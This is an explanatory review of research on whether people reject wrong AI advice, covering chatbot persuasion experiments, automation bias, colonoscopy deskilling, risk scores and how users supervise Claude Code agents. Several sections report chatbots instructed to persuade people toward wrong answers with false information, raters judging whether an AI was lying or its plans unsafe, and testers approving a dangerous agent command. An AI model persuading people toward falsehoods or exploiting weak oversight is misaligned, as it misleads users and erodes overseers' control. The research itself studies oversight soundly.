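Some comparisons give experts and lay people different tasks. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 clinicians who judged skin conditions and 104 lay people who played blackjack, each with advice from an AI. Any difference between the two groups could come from the people, the tasks or the AIs, which differed in accuracy. The skin AI was correct on 70% of the clinicians' cases, while one of the blackjack AIs was correct on nearly all of its test cases.

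Researchers can also vary how much people know by giving them different tasks. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on two tasks. People predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what kind of trees covered a piece of land, and they felt they knew more about one subject than the other. This design avoids comparing professionals with the public. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and feeling knowledgeable about a subject isn't the same as being good at it, as the confident Barrett's experts showed.

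Researchers could test the effect of practice with an AI by recruiting radiologists with the same training and seniority and giving half of them an AI for a year. They could then test everyone on the same scans, with and without the AI's advice.

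## Experiments with chatbot advice

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gave one kind of advice about one kind of case, such as a label for a photograph or a diagnosis for a scan. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject in fluent text. In one afternoon, the trainee dermatologist might use one to interpret a blood test, check a drug dose and draft a letter to a patient.

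Errors in a chatbot's advice are probably harder to catch. A chatbot usually gives reasons with its answer, and reasons can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its errors also seldom follow a pattern as simple as inked skin or small circles. If it gets a drug dose wrong, a trainee may never ask about that drug again. Even if she finds a pattern, a new version of the model may soon replace the old one and make different errors.

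Some direct evidence suggests that conversation makes wrong advice more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI recommended wrong answers to questions that students had answered correctly and confidently. Of the students who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer.

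### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions of this kind, and two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. In a second experiment, people followed about three quarters of the wrong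 answers, with or without a 30-second time limit.

Many people who follow a chatbot's wrong answer would have given the same tempting answer without it, so following it isn't always harmful. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot were right 46% of the time. People with one were right 31.5% of the time on questions where it was set to be wrong, including questions where they didn't consult it. If the chatbot reduced accuracy only on the questions where people consulted it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 percentage points. That would mean about a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a right one.

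On the same assumption, people kept at most 43% of the answers they would have got right alone. RSR was higher in the bird and hotel-review experiments, at 65% or more, perhaps because people had to answer before seeing the advice.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident, so the extra errors don't seem to have made them warier.

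People who don't know the right answer can also reject wrong advice by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether they do this. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. Depending on the experiment, participants declined to answer 17% to 44% of the time without the chatbot and 1% to 8% of the time with it.

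One of the experiments also recorded how confident people were. These are the results for participants who had no money at stake.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Wrong answer | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 |

The chatbot must have given answers to people who had none and also led some people to give up right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on it can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone whose own chatbot usually gets facts right could reasonably prefer a chatbot's answer to no answer, especially when there is no penalty for a mistake.

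These experiments cannot measure how often people end up with wrong answers from chatbots in everyday use, because the researchers decided how often the chatbot would be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. If a chatbot were wrong about 5 of 100 ordinary questions and people accepted 80% of its wrong answers, they would accept 4 wrong answers, far fewer than in the film experiments.

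The 80% may not apply to everyday use either. People know more about their own work than about the colour of a cartoon turtle, which should help them notice errors. But they also come across fewer errors at work, so they have less reason to check.

### Fewer corrections despite higher accuracy

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. At least three raters answered each question under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's.

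Some raters worked without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In another condition, Google's model Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often each group was right. The figures for questions that the models got right were calculated from other rates that Shi and colleagues report.

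| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Gemini's smaller tasks | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |

Raters were more accurate overall with Gemini's help. In every 100 questions, they were right on roughly 7 more of those Gemini got right, but 5 fewer of those it got wrong. With Sonnet's help, the losses were slightly larger than the gains, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

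Raters judging one set of detailed plans for AI agents recognised 90% of the unsafe plans without help, 81% with Sonnet's help and 85% with Gemini's. With either model's help, they got better at recognising safe plans. The help seems to have made them more likely to call any plan safe, which may be a bad trade-off when the errors are dangerous.

Showing people alternatives didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on the questions about lying, and 16% did on a set of questions about human values. Picking at random would have done better, since the list had at most three answers. The raters weren't deferring to Sonnet's ranking, because they didn't know it and the answers were in random order. They may have been prone to the same mistakes as Sonnet, or its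 rationale for the top-ranked answer may have been the most convincing.

Shi and colleagues describe this comparison as observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference between conditions. They also counted a model as wrong if it answered incorrectly when working alone, but its advice to raters could differ from that answer. For instance, on some factual questions the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping. The results therefore show that raters' mistakes overlapped more with the model's, but not exactly how often raters accepted wrong advice.

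### Money, feedback and training

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people answered the same kind of tempting questions. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the money nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
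|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Right on the question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given money and feedback rejected more wrong advice and less right advice, so they must have been better at telling the two apart (d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3). But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. The money may have made people work through the problems from the start. Accuracy without the chatbot and rejection of wrong advice both rose by 22 percentage points, so better reasoning about the questions could explain most of the gain. Feedback may also have taught people that the obvious answer was usually wrong. That would have helped them catch the chatbot's errors too, because its wrong answers were always the obvious ones,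 which is rarely the case in ordinary use.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money separately in three of their experiments. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to the chatbot, money raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the third. When the chatbot was optional, people with money at stake consulted it less often. They may have relied more on their own memory of the films, but the researchers didn't record whether they looked the answers up elsewhere. Since nearly all the advice was wrong, greater wariness of any advice would also have produced the gain in right answers.

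Even with money at stake, people used the chatbot to their detriment. The results of the first of these experiments imply that people with the chatbot lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without it. They could have avoided losing any money by declining every question.

Training might help if people don't know how chatbots fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned doctors to receive chatbot advice with deliberate errors or without errors. Every participant needed at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar model, according to the trial's registry entry, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

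The trial was therefore designed to measure how much wrong advice harms trained doctors. It can't show whether training reduces the harm, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. To find out, researchers could give the 10 hours of training to a random half of a group of untrained doctors, then test all of them with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

### Change over five conversations

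Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues compared groups of people or conditions, and their main results don't show whether anyone improved with practice. The trial of doctors also compared two groups. Jones and colleagues followed people across conversations, but only for five conversations in a single session.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to use false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the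 student's first answer to a question they had felt unsure about.

Students learned from the feedback how reliable their chatbot was. When the always-right chatbot disagreed with students, it persuaded 80% of them in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded 95% of its students and the always-wrong one persuaded 61%.

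But they didn't show they could tell its good advice from bad. In the fifth conversation, the chatbots across all groups persuaded 76% of students when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one. Of the 24 students whose chatbot had always been right before but now argued against a right answer, 23 gave up that answer.

A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the right answers. In the fifth conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded 90% of its students and the always-wrong one persuaded 89%. Students with the always-right chatbot said it made fewer mistakes, but this didn't affect how often they followed it.

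Students could tell right advice from wrong to some extent when they felt sure of their own answers, as they did in the first four conversations. In the first conversation of the two experiments, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.8). In the experiment without feedback, this difference didn't grow over the first four conversations. This is direct but weak evidence about practice without feedback. The chatbot disagreed with each student only twice in those conversations, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

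The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or no feedback, and to have conversations or see one-line hints. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
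|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback helped students reject the wrong answer if the chatbot had always been wrong. If it had always been right, feedback seems to have made them worse at rejecting its first error: 67% of students who got feedback accepted it, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned to test this difference, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it in groups of this size. They conclude that people trust chatbots from the start and lose trust only when they see errors. But the difference suggests that a good record can also increase trust when people begin with a strong opinion of their own.

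The always-right group's experience is probably closer to ordinary use, since few people would keep using a chatbot that was always wrong. A person who checks her chatbot's answers and finds them all correct may be badly prepared for the first wrong answer.

### What people can do without the chatbot

Five conversations are too few to show how months of using a chatbot affect people's own knowledge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI help repeatedly improved people's work but left them no better, or even worse, when they later worked alone. The outcome depended heavily on how people and the AI worked together.

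A programmer who has a chatbot write code with an unfamiliar library and fix whatever breaks may finish the job without learning to find faults in such code. She would need that skill to catch any faults that remain in the chatbot's code.

Controlled experiments can measure such a loss of learning, but only in small groups. Usage logs cover far more people, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that they record how people use existing skills and don't show whether people are forming new ones.

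## Workplace records and surveys of long-term use

Few of the experiments lasted longer than an afternoon, while people at work may use the same AI for years. Workplace records cover that longer period, and the decisions in them have real consequences. But the records rarely show which advice was wrong, because nobody knew at the time. Researchers have to find errors that were discovered later, or measure something else, such as productivity, how well people work without the AI, or how often they intervene.

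### Risk scores that a fault made wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely each child is to end up in care or be reported again, and shows the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for ending up in care is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

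The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of real facts about families, which made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some were far apart. The records cover about 17 months of work with the tool, through December 2017.

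Workers often overruled the tool. They investigated 66% of the calls marked mandatory and rejected the mark on the rest. They rejected 43% of the wrong marks and roughly 29% of the right ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, close to the weak discrimination in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

Workers seem to have coped better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

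Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's data system, which had the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. A worker who read the file and ignored the score would therefore also have investigated more of the underestimated calls, without having to notice that a score was wrong. The workers did not ignore the score altogether, though. After the tool arrived, they investigated about the same share of calls as before, around 45%, but chose more of the high-scoring ones.

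The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Even a correctly calculated score is a prediction that can be wrong about a particular child. Records change after a call, for example when someone identifies a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation added facts that raised the recalculated score, the worker who ordered the investigation would appear to have spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the fault affected the scores more than these changes did.

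These figures are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether workers got better at rejecting wrong scores. One comparison hints that they learned something about the task. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a mandatory mark. Afterwards, they investigated about 71% of such calls, even when the fault had made the score far too low. A low score can't have prompted the extra investigations. Workers may have learned from the tool which facts in a family's history matter, or the calls with the worst errors may have been more obviously serious.

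De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to judge calls before they had a score. They ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well. Researchers could use records like these to help answer that by comparing workers hired before and after August 2016. They could also compare how each worker responded to wrong scores in the first months and a year later.

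### Task experience and seniority

In *Friend or Foe?*, a field study of medical coders, Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023) separated experience with a task from seniority, since a long-serving employee may have done the task thousands of times or may have moved on to supervising others. Medical coders read patients' charts and translate the diagnoses into standard codes. The researchers built an AI to help coders at a publicly traded company and measured how much it raised their productivity. Inovalon, a healthcare data company, funded the work.

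Coders with more task experience gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. The researchers attributed this to senior coders' lower trust in the AI, not to seniority itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), an announcement by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, they explain that senior workers, who have broader responsibilities and see more risk in relying on the AI, react more strongly to its imperfections.

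The first result fits the calculation about when checking is worthwhile, because someone who has coded thousands of charts can probably judge a suggested code with little effort. The senior coders' distrust looks more like a higher threshold for accepting advice, although it may also be sensible if they are held responsible for the errors.

Productivity doesn't show whether junior or senior coders were better at rejecting wrong codes, because checking reduces the number of charts a coder can finish. Suppose each chart has one suggested code and the AI is wrong on one chart in ten. A junior coder accepts every code and finishes 50 charts a day, 5 of them with errors. A senior coder checks every code, finishes 40 charts and catches 3 of the AI's 4 errors. By this measure, the junior coder gained more from the AI, but she also let through five times as many errors.

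The number of charts someone has coded also measures practice at coding, and they may have done most of that coding before using the AI. The study therefore separates task experience from rank, but doesn't show how people change as they use an AI for longer.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

People who do less of a task themselves because an AI helps them may become worse at it, which is called deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happens to doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

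Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

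HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large. The doctors had used the AI for only a few months, which is longer than an experiment but much shorter than a career.

Colonoscopies in the second period were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so those two groups can be compared fairly. But the drop occurred between the two periods, and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

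A heavier workload is one possible cause of the fall in adenoma detection. If the centres became busier, doctors may have had less time to inspect each patient and so found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Researchers could check this by comparing how many procedures each doctor performed per day and how long each inspection took in the two periods.

A change in the patients could also lower the detection rate. In the study's statistical model, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma that younger patients had. But the odds of detection were 31% lower after the AI arrived when the model adjusted for age and sex, and about 27% lower without adjustment. Differences in age group and sex therefore don't seem to explain the drop, though differences that the model left out still could.

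The journal later printed several letters about the study and a reply from three of the researchers, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori. They describe the study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions, and call for rigorous trials that pay close attention to control conditions and to changes in skill over time. One letter suggested that less experienced doctors may be more vulnerable. The researchers agree that this matters for training but say the evidence is scarce.

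They also argue that deskilling may have made AI look better than it is. Many trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI. If the doctors in a trial have become used to the AI, they may do worse without it than they did before they started using it. Part of the AI's apparent benefit would then come from this decline.

### When lost skill would let more errors through

The colonoscopy study measured what doctors found with the AI switched off, so they had no advice to reject in the main comparison. A loss of unaided skill could still matter when the AI is on, depending on the kind of error.

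When the AI fails to mark a real polyp, the doctor can catch the error only by finding the polyp herself, which is very close to the skill the study measured. Suppose 100 patients each have one adenoma, and the AI misses 10 of the adenomas. A doctor working alone used to find 80 of the 100 and now finds 63, a relative drop of about a fifth, as in the study.

| Which adenomas she no longer finds alone | AI misses that she caught before | AI misses that she catches now |
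|---|---|---|
| Only ones that the AI marks | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| An even mixture | 8 of 10 | about 6 of 10 |
| 8 that the AI misses and 9 that it marks | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lost skill weakens a doctor's oversight of the AI only if it makes her worse at finding the polyps that the AI misses when it is on. She may search less carefully on days without AI because she has come to expect its marks, but search as well as ever when it is running. Or she may hardly search at all while the AI is on, and then she would catch few of its misses even if her unaided skill were intact.

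The AI can also mark healthy tissue. The doctor then has to recognise that the marked spot isn't a polyp, which is a different skill from finding polyps. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a published letter that an AI that reliably spots polyps could leave doctors more attention for telling lesions apart and for exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and distinguish it from automation bias, in which a doctor follows a wrong suggestion in the moment. If they are right, a doctor could get worse at finding polyps but better at rejecting false alarms.

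In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov give a reason to doubt this. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI assistance and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. That would make doctors worse at catching both kinds of error, but it would be a change in how they search, which they might be able to reverse quickly.

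Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. This would reveal a loss of unaided skill. To find out whether doctors reject wrong advice, a hospital would also need recordings of colonoscopies with the AI on, and independent experts to identify the AI's misses and false alarms. It could then compare how often the same doctor caught these errors in her first month with the AI and after a year.

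### What workers report about their own checking

People can also miss errors because they no longer look for them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks they had done with AI and reported, for each task, whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made this easier or harder. Critical thinking included setting clear goals, refining the instructions and checking the AI's output against other sources or their own knowledge.

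People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. Many said their work had shifted from producing material to verifying and adapting the AI's output. The reasons people gave for not checking included time pressure, a belief that checking wasn't part of their job, and difficulty improving the AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects.

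The models of checking effort predict this pattern. If people were confident in the AI mainly on tasks it did well, they may have been right to check less. Lee and colleagues didn't score the AI's answers, so the survey can't show whether confident users let more errors through.

The answers also depend on what people noticed and remembered. Someone who accepts a wrong answer without realising it will probably remember the task as a success. Someone who reports little effort may have become quick at checking. As Lee and colleagues point out, a person who uses the AI's text unchanged may have examined it carefully first. Before the questions, participants read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the accuracy of code. The examples clarified the questions, but they may also have encouraged people to remember doing more checking than they did.

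The survey asked people only once, so it doesn't show whether their confidence grew or their checking declined with use. Less checking could also be a cause of higher confidence rather than a result, because people who check less find fewer errors that would lower their confidence.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Usage logs don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers, which can take actions itself, such as editing files and running commands. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, which gave the user a recommendation to accept or reject. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it when they wanted to step in.

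| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between the user's message and the moment it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users change strategy, monitoring the agent instead of approving every step. It suggests that these users may also have sharper instincts for when to intervene.

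The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users stop more errors. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she seldom needs to interrupt. For example, she might refuse six bad actions and interrupt one in her first month, then interrupt four a few months later with automatic approval on. Her interruptions would quadruple, but she would stop four bad actions instead of seven. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

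Users may interrupt the agent for reasons other than an error. Claude, the AI model behind the product, sorted the interruptions by reason. In 32%, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. The analysis doesn't report whether users were right to interrupt, or how many wrong actions they allowed.

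The experienced users are also people who chose to keep using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers always use automatic approval and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave, the share of users who use automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Following the same people from their first session would separate this effect from learning.

Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and its conclusions suit its business. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its internal figures are also ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times its employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, so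 the drop does not show how well they caught the mistakes that remained.

A second analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used Claude to rate users' expertise in the task in about 400,000 sessions. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

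Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so catching several errors could raise a person's rating. Experts may well be better at recovering from the agent's errors, but some of the link between expertise and recovery may come from how the researchers measured expertise. Also, the ratings measure knowledge of the task, which a person may have gained long before using an agent.

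The clearest figures on rejecting wrong recommendations come from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, not from its logs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

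Testers appeared to get worse with practice, but the result concerns a single session, and those who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. They also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic published the result when it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The reported results don't include how often testers rejected safe commands early and late in a session, so they don't show whether testers had become worse at recognising danger or had started approving everything.
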